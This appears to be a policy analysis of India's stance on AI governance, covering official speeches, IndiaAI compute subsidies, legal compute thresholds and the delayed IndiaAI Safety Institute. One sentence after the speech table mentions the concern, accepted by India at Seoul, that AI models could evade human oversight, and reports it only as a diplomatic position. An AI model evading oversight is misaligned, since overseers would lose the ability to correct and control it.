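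The development claim was much more prominent in Paris in February 2025, when Modi was co-chair. He asked for common standards to address risks, then added, "Governance is also about ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South," according to the text on PMIndia, the prime minister's official website. He said those countries lacked compute, talent, data and money. He mentioned that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, and replied only that humans hold the key to their own future.

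Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, came closest to the language of frontier safety in his foreword to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published shortly before the New Delhi summit. He called safety and security critical priorities and described three methods as practical: evaluating models, setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and making "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take a particular precaution if a model crosses a threshold. He also called fair access to compute and data essential.

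Modi spoke at greater length in New Delhi on 19 February, when he introduced a vision called MANAV, the Hindi word for human, whose five letters stand for ethics, accountable governance, national sovereignty, inclusion and legitimacy. In the full text, published on narendramodi.in as *PM Modi outlines the M.A.N.A.V. vision for AI* (2026), he also compared AI to nuclear power to show that a powerful technology can destroy or help, not to complain about how nuclear suppliers had treated India. The global standards he asked for were labels on AI-generated content, watermarks and protection for children.

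He was more ambitious in an interview with the news agency ANI that month, transcribed in PMIndia's *India should be among the top three AI superpowers globally* (2026). He wanted a "global compact on AI" built on human oversight, safety by design, transparency and bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism, and he compared it to the international rules for aviation and shipping.

In July 2026 Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, spoke in Geneva at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created this forum so that every member state, along with companies and civil society, could discuss AI rules. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that he asked for human oversight and respect for human rights, and warned against letting technology "outrun diplomacy". He also said the Global South must close its capacity gaps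 before it can take a meaningful part in governing AI.

Jaishankar, the foreign minister, spoke about AI several times at the UN in September. He warned a meeting of developing countries against new divides, defended national models in the General Assembly, and co-chaired a session on AI and maritime security with his Greek counterpart. Prokerala's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026) reports that he paired "democratic access to AI resources" with secure and trustworthy systems.

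His most recent speech, on 3 December at the Global Technology Summit in New Delhi, was mostly about power. According to Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026), he argued that technology is spreading too fast for any country to control the international order as tightly as before, and called the result an "unstable equilibrium". In his view, AI had no "Sputnik moment" because companies sell it widely and open-source developers give it away. One of his examples was the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group, who he said had used AI to make up for a lack of resources.

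| Speaker and occasion | Demands for developing countries | Dangers mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekhar, Bletchley, November 2023 | None reported | Harm to users |
| Modi, Paris, February 2025 | Access | Bias, disinformation, deepfakes, cyber security, job losses |
| Vaishnaw, foreword, February 2026 | Access | Dangerous capabilities, high-impact failures |
| Modi, New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, voice | Deepfakes, crime, terrorism, harm to children |
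| Kirti Vardhan Singh, Geneva, July 2026 | Voice, a version of sequence | Misuse, wider inequality |
| Jaishankar, UN, September 2026 | Access, voice, a right to build models | Bias, misuse, hostile reconnaissance |
| Jaishankar, New Delhi, December 2026 | None reported | Armed groups using AI |

In Seoul in 2024, India accepted the concern about AI models evading human oversight. In the published accounts, none of these officials repeated that concern, although Modi and Kirti Vardhan Singh both asked for human oversight in general terms. The officials talked mostly about the dangers of people misusing AI, which their voters already face.

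### Access

The case for wider access to AI starts from an imbalance that few people dispute. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres, and that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, while in some countries more than half do. Indian officials add that AI could greatly improve health care, farming and schools. Their argument also depends on the assumption that wider sharing would not create dangers that outweigh these benefits, which they discuss much less.

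Access to finished models is compatible with strict testing, because a company can test a model and then offer it everywhere. A country with no testers of its own gains the most from tests done elsewhere. Indians already have this access, as long as the supplier's government allows it. To build such models itself, India would need chips. A demand for chips has no bearing on testing, but it conflicts with any agreement that works by limiting their supply.

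Modi's argument for openness is harder to reconcile with testing. He said in New Delhi that some countries and companies consider AI a "strategic asset" to be developed confidentially, but that India disagrees. He called transparency the greatest safeguard, according to the English version of PMIndia's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He argued that if developers share their code, millions of young people can make it better and safer.

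This argument works well for ordinary software, where a stranger who finds a flaw can report it and the developer can fix it. It works less well for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. Under a strict testing regime, testers must be able to conclude that a developer should not release a model at all, and a rule that developers always share their work would not allow that. But Modi did not say whether he meant frontier models in particular, or whether "codes" included the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Vaishnaw wrote of "responsible openness", which leaves room to withhold a dangerous model, and India later accepted controlled release in a joint statement with Japan.

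Sibi George, a senior diplomat, made the broadest version of the access demand when he spoke for India at the UN Security Council in September 2025. "Access to technologies for developmental uses must not be restricted," he said (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*). But a general-purpose model has no separate developmental version. The model that helps a laboratory in Pune design a vaccine may also help someone else design a pathogen. Taken literally, George's principle would forbid any limit on releasing that model. He was probably speaking more loosely, since he also acknowledged risks and supported efforts to regulate military AI.

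Jaishankar's Houthi example also counts against unrestricted access. If poorly funded armed groups can use AI to challenge navies, advocates of sharing it freely need to say who should be left out. Indian officials have not done so, beyond the reference to "responsible partners" in the statement with Japan.

### Voice

Indian officials argue for a say in AI rules because the rules will affect every country, and because a few rich governments writing them will overlook problems they do not have. They also assume, usually without saying so, that countries are more likely to obey rules they helped to make. Modi told leaders in New Delhi that the Global South's priorities belong at the centre of AI governance, according to PMIndia's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Jaishankar said at the UN that "large sections of humanity cannot be excluded",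 as quoted in Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). He was referring to decisions about world order and peace in general, so the remark applies only indirectly to AI.

Okolo and Raji give the complaint some support. They note that two influential sets of AI principles, from the OECD and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, are spreading even though most developing countries had no part in them. India, however, is a poor example of this exclusion. It chaired the Global Partnership when Chandrasekhar spoke at Bletchley, and it has since co-chaired one summit and hosted another. Countries such as Zambia or Bolivia have a much stronger grievance.

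The demand for a voice is compatible with strict frontier testing. Including more countries could even produce stricter rules, since most of them have no frontier company to protect. Kenya and South Africa, which have no such company, backed mandatory testing in September 2026. Most of the practical difficulty comes from the choice of forum. Kirti Vardhan Singh insisted that the Global Dialogue belongs at the UN because the UN can build a global consensus. But seeking consensus among more than 190 governments is slow and gives the most reluctant ones considerable power, while frontier models change within months.

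In June 2026, India's ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, addressed Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chair the UN's new scientific panel on AI. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel* (Parvathaneni, 2026), he accepted that the panel should study risks rigorously but said that risks should not be its "sole focus". He wanted the panel to give equal attention to how developing countries can benefit, and told it to keep strictly to its mandate and avoid "policy prescription".

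Parvathaneni's conditions would allow the panel to report that a class of models was dangerous, although a sceptic could read them as an attempt to keep it quiet. The insistence on equal attention would probably leave the panel with less time for frontier risks. The ban on prescription has a parallel in Bengio's own International AI Safety Report, which makes no specific policy recommendations because governments are more willing to accept findings from scientists who do not tell them what to do.

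India wants governments in particular to have this voice. The Permanent Mission of India's *India's Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA* (2026), a list of official aims for the current General Assembly session, says India will argue for the "primacy of Member States" on AI. That would give Kenya's government a say alongside America's, but less of a say to Kenyan researchers or to the companies whose cooperation any testing agreement needs.

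### Non-discrimination

Indian officials have hardly argued against AI rules that would create permanent classes of state, although India long opposed the nuclear treaty for doing so. This may be because nobody has yet proposed such a rule. The closest they have come is Jaishankar's statement to the UN General Assembly: "We believe in the right of each nation, to shape its eco-system." According to Webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026), he said this included each nation developing its own models and deploying them in line with its own goals.

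Jaishankar did not say whether he meant the right narrowly or broadly. In the narrow sense, no country should need the existing AI powers' permission to enter the field. This is compatible with strict testing, and applying the same test to American, Chinese and Indian models would be a good example of non-discrimination. In the broad sense, national goals would override any condition set by outsiders, which would rule out mandatory testing by an international body.

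Modi's comparison with aviation favours the narrow sense. Any country may build aircraft, but the aircraft must meet safety standards before carrying passengers abroad, and the standards are no easier for manufacturers in poor countries. If Indian officials accept that model for AI, they have already conceded most of what a testing agreement would require. However, Modi made the comparison in a single sentence and did not mention certification.

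A halt to frontier development would be much harder to reconcile with non-discrimination. Even if it applied the same rule to every country, it could leave the United States and China with the strongest models and everyone else without them. Indian officials could then reasonably object that an equal rule had created two classes of state. To meet that objection, a halt would have to address existing models, for example by giving other countries supervised use of them.

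Modi's stated goal is for India to be among the top three AI superpowers by 2047. A government with that ambition accepts a hierarchy among countries but wants rules that allow it to reach the top. It may be less interested in protecting countries that have no prospect of getting there.

The same Priorities Paper calls for "universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable" nuclear disarmament, but its paragraph on AI uses the terms "transparency, equity, and inclusivity" instead. The most important omission is verification, because an agreement to restrain frontier AI would depend on someone being able to check compliance.

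### Sequence

The argument for sequence, or building capacity before imposing duties, is that testing and regulation need skilled people and money that poor countries do not have. Imposing duties early would use up scarce talent or produce rules that are not enforced. Kirti Vardhan Singh came closest to making this argument in Geneva, when he said that the Global South must first close its capacity gaps. But as IANS paraphrases him, he was talking about taking part in governance and did not say that duties should wait. His point is also in tension with the demand for voice, since countries that must build capacity first will have little influence on rules that others are writing now.

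Other officials have said nearly the opposite. Vaishnaw wrote that the world must fill the gaps in managing AI's risks "alongside innovation", and Modi told ANI that strong safeguards can coexist with innovation. India's domestic guidelines include the principle "Innovation over Restraint", which gives some priority to building first, but that is a rule for India's own regulators, not a demand on other countries.

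Some developing countries have not waited to propose AI laws either. Okolo and Raji describe bills before the legislatures of Nigeria and Kenya. Critics say that the Kenyan bill lacks effective enforcement, and the Nigerian one does not sort AI systems by level of risk. These weaknesses support the premise that capacity matters, but they do not show that either country would have done better without a bill.

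In climate negotiations, India relies on "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that all countries must act but that richer ones, which caused most past emissions, must do more. It has not applied this principle to AI. The Priorities Paper invokes it for climate but not for AI, which it discusses two paragraphs later. Perhaps Indian diplomats see no need for the principle while the UN has no AI duties to divide between richer and poorer countries. They may also prefer not to claim a poor country's exemption in a field where their prime minister wants India to be in the top three.

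Delaying testing duties for developing countries could weaken frontier testing, depending on what triggers those duties. If the trigger is a model's capabilities, most developing countries already have the delay they want, because they have no models capable enough to be covered. That rule is compatible with even the strictest testing. If countries are exempted because of their income, the delay conflicts directly with frontier testing. A dangerous model is just as dangerous if it comes from a poor country, and foreign companies could move their training to wherever the duties were lightest. The Emirati-owned supercomputer planned for India, which will operate under Indian rules, shows that foreign-owned computing under local rules is practical.

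### Do officials say that safety rules are meant to hold India back?

None of these officials made that charge in the published accounts. The accounts are a small sample of what Indian officials say about AI, and somebody may have made the charge in Parliament or in a television interview. But these were prominent occasions, and several had audiences from developing countries that would have welcomed it.

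George's statement to the Security Council comes nearest. He warned against stigmatising technologies and restricting access to them, which implies that somebody is doing both. But he did not name anyone or suggest a motive, and he complained about how restrictions affect development. He was also speaking in a debate on peace and security, where India has its own reasons to keep rules on military technology narrow.

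Modi was more dismissive of people who worry about AI, though he did not accuse them of anything. He told the New Delhi summit that some people see *bhay* (fear) in AI and always talk that way, while others see *bhagya* (fortune), and that India sees fortune. In Hindi the line is mainly a pun, and he asked for global standards in the same address, though a listener could take the line as permission to ignore safety warnings.

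Several other remarks sound like the containment objection but are about other things. Modi wanted AI's benefits not to be "hoarded by early adopters", which is a complaint about distribution. Jaishankar told the General Assembly that "market denial" undermines the Global South's right to industrialise, but he was talking about trade, in a passage on food, fuel and fertiliser. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, wanted a strategy against technology denial, meaning supply cut-offs rather than safety tests.

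China's government has been blunter. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI, and using technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt the supply chain. Unlike George, China was alleging intent, and diplomats understood that it meant the United States. But it was objecting to blocs and export controls, not to safety rules. In the same document it asked for testing based on levels of risk, and two weeks later it accepted the Bletchley Declaration.

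The most direct statement that safety policy itself harms developing countries came from the American official Michael Kratsios in New Delhi. On this evidence, India's own speeches do little to spread the containment objection, though they supply premises that others can use to support it. A government that has heard for two years that access is a right and that fear of AI is a habit of mind could easily conclude that a testing treaty is a trap. India can also endorse sharper language without using it in its own speeches. Parvathaneni, for instance, aligned India with a statement from the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, before he made his own.

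### If these are bargaining positions

A diplomat might reply that this analysis takes the speeches too seriously. On this view, India asks for access, voice and equal treatment because it wants chips and a seat in international decision-making, and it would drop the principles once it had them. Its nuclear diplomacy ended that way. Vague claims also fit this view, because India can ask for more later if it hasn't specified its demands.

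The reply is probably partly right, but a bargaining position can also be sincere. A trade union that asks for 10% and settles for 6% may still believe that its members deserve 10%. Governments seeking restraint might find India easier to deal with if it is bargaining than if it is convinced of its argument, because they could offer it something in return.

Better evidence would come from cases where India's interests and its stated principles diverge. If India secured reliable access to American models and kept pressing for Kenya and Bangladesh to have it too, it would be hard to describe its demand for access as only bargaining for its own benefit. If it stopped raising the issue, the bargaining view would be much stronger. Washington's assurance of continued access in June 2026 was a partial test. Jaishankar still raised access at the UN that September, but India's own problem was not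 really settled, since another order could reverse the assurance, and he risked nothing by repeating the point.

No Indian official has said publicly what package of chips, models or training would persuade India to join an agreement on mandatory testing. A government that wanted to act as a bridge would have reason to disclose its terms so that other developing countries could adopt them, while one that was only bargaining would rather keep its minimum secret.

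The number of speeches is a poor measure of how strongly Indian officials believe the development argument, because much of the repetition is officials restating one position. George quoted Modi's Paris address, and the Priorities Paper adopts the MANAV acronym. Differences in emphasis may reflect the ministries' work. Vaishnaw, the IT minister, wrote about thresholds, and his ministry deals with companies and models, while Jaishankar, the foreign minister, wrote about the rights of nations, and his ministry deals with votes and alliances. Exact wording can also mislead, because Kirti Vardhan Singh's remark about capacity comes from a news agency's paraphrase and Modi gave much of his New Delhi address in Hindi.

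Vaishnaw's foreword shows how little such words commit a government to. He praised capability thresholds in February 2026, and within weeks his government published a summit declaration that contained none. The Global Dialogue meets again in 2027, and the mission has said it will argue there for equity and for democratising AI resources. If the diplomats need to propose a text, they will have to decide whether equity means cheaper access, a vote or an exemption from testing.

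## What India's compute subsidies buy

Indian officials ask other governments for affordable access to AI, and India subsidises some of that access at home. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private companies rent out GPUs and the government pays part of the price for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. In theory, the pool could train a model large enough to fall under today's AI laws. But it is still far smaller than what the leading developers use, and much of it has sat idle. Most kinds of restraint would therefore do little to hold India back for now, though limits on chip supply are a major exception.

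### How the scheme works

The cabinet approved the mission on 7 March 2024, with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore (a little over $1 billion) over five years and a target of 10,000 GPUs. More than 40% of the money goes to compute, according to a Takshashila analysis that Sahdev (2026) cites in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*.

The government asks companies to bid an hourly price for each type of chip, then approves, or "empanels", the successful ones as suppliers. It does not buy the chips itself. The first call opened in August 2024 and drew 19 bidders, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a reply to a parliamentary question. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported in October that ten companies got through the first round and four more the second,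 though the government had told parliament in August that there were 15. The suppliers include Reliance's Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and the data-centre company Yotta.

The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament in March that the pool had 38,231 GPUs, the latest exact official count, according to IANS (2026). There are also 1,050 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The first round supplied 18,693 of the GPUs. Most were Nvidia H100s (12,896), a standard chip for training large models, and the rest included 1,480 H200s, which have more memory, and some AMD chips. The government does not seem to have published a breakdown of the whole pool.

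Officials call these GPUs "onboarded", which does not always mean they are running. By June 2025 suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs the government had approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Promised additions have also been slow. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, IT minister Vaishnaw said 20,000 more GPUs would arrive "in the coming weeks", according to the National e-Governance Division's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026). In October officials were still describing a bidding round for 10,000.

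Applicants register on a government website and submit a short proposal. Requests for up to 50 GPUs and 5,000 GPU-hours without a subsidy get quick approval. A committee judges all other requests on clarity, national importance, social benefit and the team's experience, and can subsidize up to 40% of the cost. This account comes from the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science. Amazon Web Services, which competes with Indian cloud providers, supported the Centre's project.

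Bids over the first three rounds averaged about Rs 115 per GPU-hour, and about Rs 140 for an H100. A 40% subsidy brings the average down to Rs 69, close to the Rs 65 (roughly 75 US cents) that the government advertises. An H100 cost users Rs 92 in July 2025, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. The subsidy may not be the main reason for the low prices. The Centre for Society and Policy found that an Indian provider listed the A100, an older Nvidia chip, at about Rs 180 an hour, while international clouds charged Rs 325 to Rs 363.

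Companies building large models from scratch get better terms. Outlook Business reported that the state covers their whole compute bill, but its figures for Sarvam show a subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore on a bill of Rs 246.71 crore, or 40%. The state may be taking shares in return for the rest. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the government would acquire a stake linked to subsidised compute, in a funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion. The remaining Rs 148 crore is worth about $17 million, or just over 1% of that valuation, which is consistent with the reported 1-2% stake.

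### Idle chips and unspent money

By March the mission had approved 190 projects. Government bodies ran 78 of them, start-ups and small businesses 76, and academics and researchers 27. By August the total had reached 237 projects with 9.3 million GPU-hours between them, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is about 3% of the roughly 335 million hours that 38,231 GPUs would provide if they ran all year.

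The August figure probably leaves out the large model builders. Sarvam alone was to have 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. The total subsidy is a better guide to how many hours the state has supported. The government had committed about Rs 440 crore by November 2025, by the Centre for Society and Policy's count. That sum would cover 31 million GPU-hours if the state paid the full H100 price, or 96 million if it paid 40% of the average price. Even the higher figure is less than a third of what the whole pool could supply in a year.

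A senior official told Business Standard in October that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." A month later, the newspaper's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026) reported that Indian founders were struggling to get GPUs and that some would delay profits to secure them.

Both accounts can be true if the idle chips are the wrong kind or are offered on the wrong terms. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told the journalist Akshita Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, that a major portion of the GPUs suit inference (running a finished model) better than training at the frontier. But companies that want inference need chips for months at a time, because they can't promise customers a service on hardware they may soon lose, and a consultant in the same article complained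 of a seven-day cap on leases.

The government's remedy is to guarantee demand. In the new round it will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and hand it out as applications arrive. It will probably also let suppliers sell spare capacity to customers worldwide at commercial rates.

Spending has been low too:

| Financial year | First budget (Rs crore) | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
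| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | About 257 by early 2026 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | – | – |

The budget figures come from *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Menon, 2026) and Business Standard (2026), which also reported the spending for 2025–26. Nearly two years into its five-year term, the mission had spent under 3% of its money, partly because the state had committed more in subsidies than it had yet paid out. Vaishnaw said in January 2026 that the first phase would end within five or six months and that a second mission with bigger funding would follow (Athrady, *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding*). The cabinet does not appear to have approved the second mission, and in October the outlay was still Rs 10,372 crore.

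Sahdev thinks the mission spends on the wrong thing. He argues that compute gets cheaper every year without India's help, so a subsidy only gives India compute a few years sooner, whereas nobody else will assemble good data in Indian languages. His point about data is persuasive, but recent evidence goes against his point about price. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in February that even six-year-old GPUs were fully booked and that prices were rising. Huang has an interest in saying this because Nvidia sells GPUs, but Indian founders also describe a shortage.

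### The models

The mission has chosen 20 of more than 500 proposals for Indian models. Twelve are for large models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, and eight are for small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property. By August, Sarvam had launched two language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Other launches included a speech model from Gnani.AI, a set of multilingual models from the academic consortium BharatGen, and a video generator from Avataar AI.

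The government selected Sarvam to build a model with 120 billion parameters, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), and the company's larger model is slightly smaller than that. It is the only one of these models with a prominent independent score, the 18 points that put it behind American, French and Chinese models of similar size in April. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*, which appears to follow an official statement, says Indian models sometimes beat leading frontier models on regional benchmarks, especially at understanding documents. That is plausible for a model trained on Indian scripts and paperwork, and it may matter more to a district office in Bihar than a coding score. But it isn't evidence of the general ability that worries people about frontier AI.

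### How far the pool would go

The compute used to train a model is roughly the number of chips, times each chip's peak speed, times the share of that speed the training run uses, times the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and 40% is a reasonable rate of use. Running 4,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, gives 4,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

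| Chips, all at H100 speed | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 4,000, about the size of Sarvam's grant | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 14,376, the H100s and H200s of the first round | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 38,231, the whole pool | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 58,231, if the 20,000 promised in February arrive | 1.8 × 10^26 |

The figures in the last two rows are too high. Some chips in the pool, such as Intel's Gaudi 2, are much slower than an H100, though some of the AMD chips are at least as fast. A bigger obstacle is that a training run needs chips that exchange data constantly over very fast links, while these chips belong to about 15 companies with data centres in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and elsewhere. The largest run the mission could support today is probably closer to the figure in the first row than the one in the third.

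Two legal thresholds fall in this range. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI applies from 10^26 operations. Training one model without interruption on Sarvam's 4,096 chips would cross the European threshold after about 71 days and the Californian one after nearly two years.

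Sarvam probably hasn't crossed either threshold. Engineers spend much of an allocation on experiments, and the company trained more than one model. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters in use and the number of tokens, or pieces of text, processed in training. A model that used all 105 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations. Sarvam's design uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time, so it would need fewer operations for the same amount of text.

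India could cross a threshold written into law and still be far behind the frontier. Estimates for the leading developers are rough because the companies publish little. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The whole Indian pool, treated as one perfect cluster of H100s, would need just over a year to match that. If the largest training runs have kept growing four- or fivefold a year, as Epoch measured in earlier years, they would now take around 4 × 10^27 operations, and the pool would need about eight years to match one.

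### Pledges and who owns them

Private plans are much larger than the mission. During the New Delhi summit, Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, pledged about $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani group pledged $100 billion by 2035. The government put the total for infrastructure at over $250 billion. These are statements of intent that stretch over many years and include power stations and buildings as well as chips. The specific projects give a better idea of who would control the capacity:

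| Project | Who owns or pays for it | Announced size |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre in Jamnagar | Reliance, with Nvidia chips | 1 gigawatt |
| "AI factory" | Larsen & Toubro, an Indian engineering group, jointly with Nvidia | About 1 gigawatt |
| GPU cluster | Yotta | Over 20,000 Nvidia chips, over $2 billion |
| AI hub in Visakhapatnam | Google | $15 billion |
| Data centre in Maharashtra | Amazon Web Services | $8.3 billion |
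| National supercomputer | G42, which belongs to the Emirati state | 8 exaflops |

The figures for Google and Amazon come from the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). Joshi treats this supercomputer as a model for middle powers. Its 8 exaflops equal about 8,000 H100s on paper, so it would add roughly a fifth to the mission's pool.

Foreign companies can also use Indian-owned compute. Nvidia will run its own cloud service inside Yotta's cluster, under a four-year deal worth over $1 billion. It also invested in Sarvam in August, so Nvidia, an American company, now supplies the chips, rents back some of the capacity and owns part of the leading customer. The government has also encouraged foreign owners. Its 2026 budget gives foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they use Indian data centres, though they must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller.

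It is unclear how much of this exists yet. Accounts of these projects mostly describe the companies' plans, and none of the owners seems to have published a running total of chips in service. In February India had about 1,280 megawatts of cloud data-centre capacity for all purposes, including banking and government services. The Jamnagar site alone would need almost that much power. India's capacity was 3% of the world's total, and the government expected it to grow four- or fivefold by 2030.

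If one of the gigawatt sites is built in full, it could power about 670,000 H100-class chips, assuming 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling. Together they could perform 10^26 operations in a little over four days. India might then host frontier training well before an Indian company could afford to do any.

### Which limits would cost India something

A high compute threshold would barely affect Indian developers today. None comes close to 10^26 operations, though a threshold of 10^25 might cover Sarvam's next model. If its planned trillion-parameter system used 100 billion parameters per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, training would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Sarvam would then have to test and document the model if it sold it in Europe. That would be a real expense for a start-up, but a small one compared with a compute bill of Rs 247 crore.

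How a freeze on AI development would affect India depends on where the limit is set. If governments agreed that nobody may build anything more capable than the best existing model, Indian developers could keep improving their models for years before reaching that limit, while the leading developers could not extend their lead. But Indian users would lose access to better models they might otherwise have rented. If each developer had to stop at its own current level, Sarvam would be permanently behind. India would probably reject that for the same reason it rejected the nuclear treaty's cut-off date.

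Testing duties triggered by a model's abilities or training compute would mostly fall on foreign companies, and might delay Indian users' access to new models by a few weeks. A duty on every developer regardless of size would also cover all 20 of the mission's chosen projects, including the small language models, which pose little severe risk. Safety is not among the four factors the mission's committee considers, but the mission could easily try out a narrow testing requirement by making it a condition of its largest grants.

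Limits on chip supply would hurt India the most. Its existing GPUs would keep working as they aged, but the new rounds and most of the private projects would stall. India is spending heavily on its own chip industry, but this will not replace Nvidia soon. Three of 12 approved plants were in commercial production by August. Of the ten that the government had approved by December 2025, nine were for assembling and testing chips and only one was for making them.

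The effect of a supply limit on India would depend on its form. If governments agreed to cap every company's largest cluster at 100,000 chips, the mission's entire pool would be unaffected, but Jamnagar could not reach full size. An American decision to sell India fewer chips could damage both, and it would be technology denial rather than restraint. An Indian official might reasonably accept the cap and resist the cut in sales, provided that the cap applied in the United States as well as India.

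Duties on data-centre operators get less attention than duties on developers, but they may affect India sooner. An agreement to restrain frontier AI would probably require checks on who is using large clusters and for what. If Indian suppliers start selling spare GPUs to customers worldwide, they will have to decide whom to refuse, and foreign developers might use them to avoid tests at home. India's refusal to cooperate with these checks could therefore do real damage to such an agreement.

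### Why object to a distant threshold

A state far below a compute threshold can still have good reasons to oppose it. One is that the threshold stays fixed while chips get faster and clusters get larger. Sarvam's grant, fully used for six months, would provide about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, so a grant four times as large would reach the Californian threshold of 10^26. India's pool grew from nothing to 38,231 GPUs in two years, so a fourfold increase is plausible. By then the leaders might be at 10^28, with models they trained before any agreement took effect.

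This objection is much stronger against a cap than against a duty to test. A cap at 10^26 would stop India from doing what the United States had already done, while a testing requirement at that level would hold India to the same rule as American companies. Governments could also set a threshold that rose as the leading developers advanced. India would then stay below it for longer, but models that were still dangerous would become exempt once enough developers had surpassed them.

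The other reason is precedent. Even a rule that binds only three or four companies needs chip registers, inspectors and a body that can revise the threshold. A government that accepts these while the threshold is high may find it hard to object when others propose lowering it, and the European Commission already has the power to change its own threshold. India also has little to gain from agreeing early if its consent will be worth more later, when it has more compute to limit. The counter-argument is that states write fairer rules when they don't yet know whom the rules will bind, and that India has no frontier company lobbying against the rules now. That advantage may not last, because the government will have a financial interest in keeping Sarvam's duties light if it becomes a shareholder in the company.

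### What the money suggests about intentions

The way the government spends is somewhat more informative about whether India means to help or hinder restraint than the size of the compute pool, which cannot show either. A government trying to reach the frontier quickly would probably concentrate its chips, as Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India urged in Singh's article. India has spread most of its grants over hundreds of projects and left most of the budget unspent. This looks more like a programme to get AI widely used than a race to the frontier, although slow procurement would produce much the same figures.

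In July 2026 the cabinet approved Rs 127,000 crore for a second semiconductor programme, about 12 times the AI mission's outlay, and justified it partly by national security and resilient supply chains, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). Most chips go into cars, phones and appliances, so AI is only part of the reason for the programme. Still, the difference in funding is consistent with the government worrying more about losing its suppliers than about having to test its models.

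India's plan for its spare GPUs may be its most revealing choice. Before the New Delhi summit, India, Egypt and Kenya led a working group that aimed to make AI resources accessible to all countries as "global public goods". But when Indian suppliers had capacity that nobody in India was using, the reported plan was to sell it abroad at commercial rates and keep the subsidised price for Indian users only.

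A poorer country's researchers would gain little from that. Setting aside 1% of the pool for them would cost about Rs 39 crore a year at the average bid price, less than 4% of the mission's current budget. The reasons nobody has announced this may be administrative, such as procurement rules or a finance ministry already unhappy with the mission's accounts. The plan to sell abroad also began as a request from the suppliers, who need the income. But India tells other countries that they should share compute, and setting aside 1% would be a cheap way to start doing so itself.

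## India's own capacity to test and govern advanced AI

Governments hesitant about a testing agreement will want to know who runs the tests and whether they can trust the results. India could reassure them more easily if it had its own testers. It announced a safety institute in January 2025 but had not formally set it up by October 2026, and nothing public suggests it has evaluated a frontier model. Indian regulators acted much faster in the spring of 2026, when a new American model seemed to threaten the country's banks.

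### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced the institute on 30 January 2025, eleven days before the Paris summit. It comes under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, and the government planned it as a network from the start. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, describes a "hub-and-spoke model" that connects universities, start-ups, companies and government bodies. The government does not seem to have published a full list of partner universities or any staff numbers.

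The magazine implied in March 2026 that the institute was already at work. But in October Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said that more safety projects would follow once the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Both accounts can be true if research has started but the institute has not yet been formally set up.

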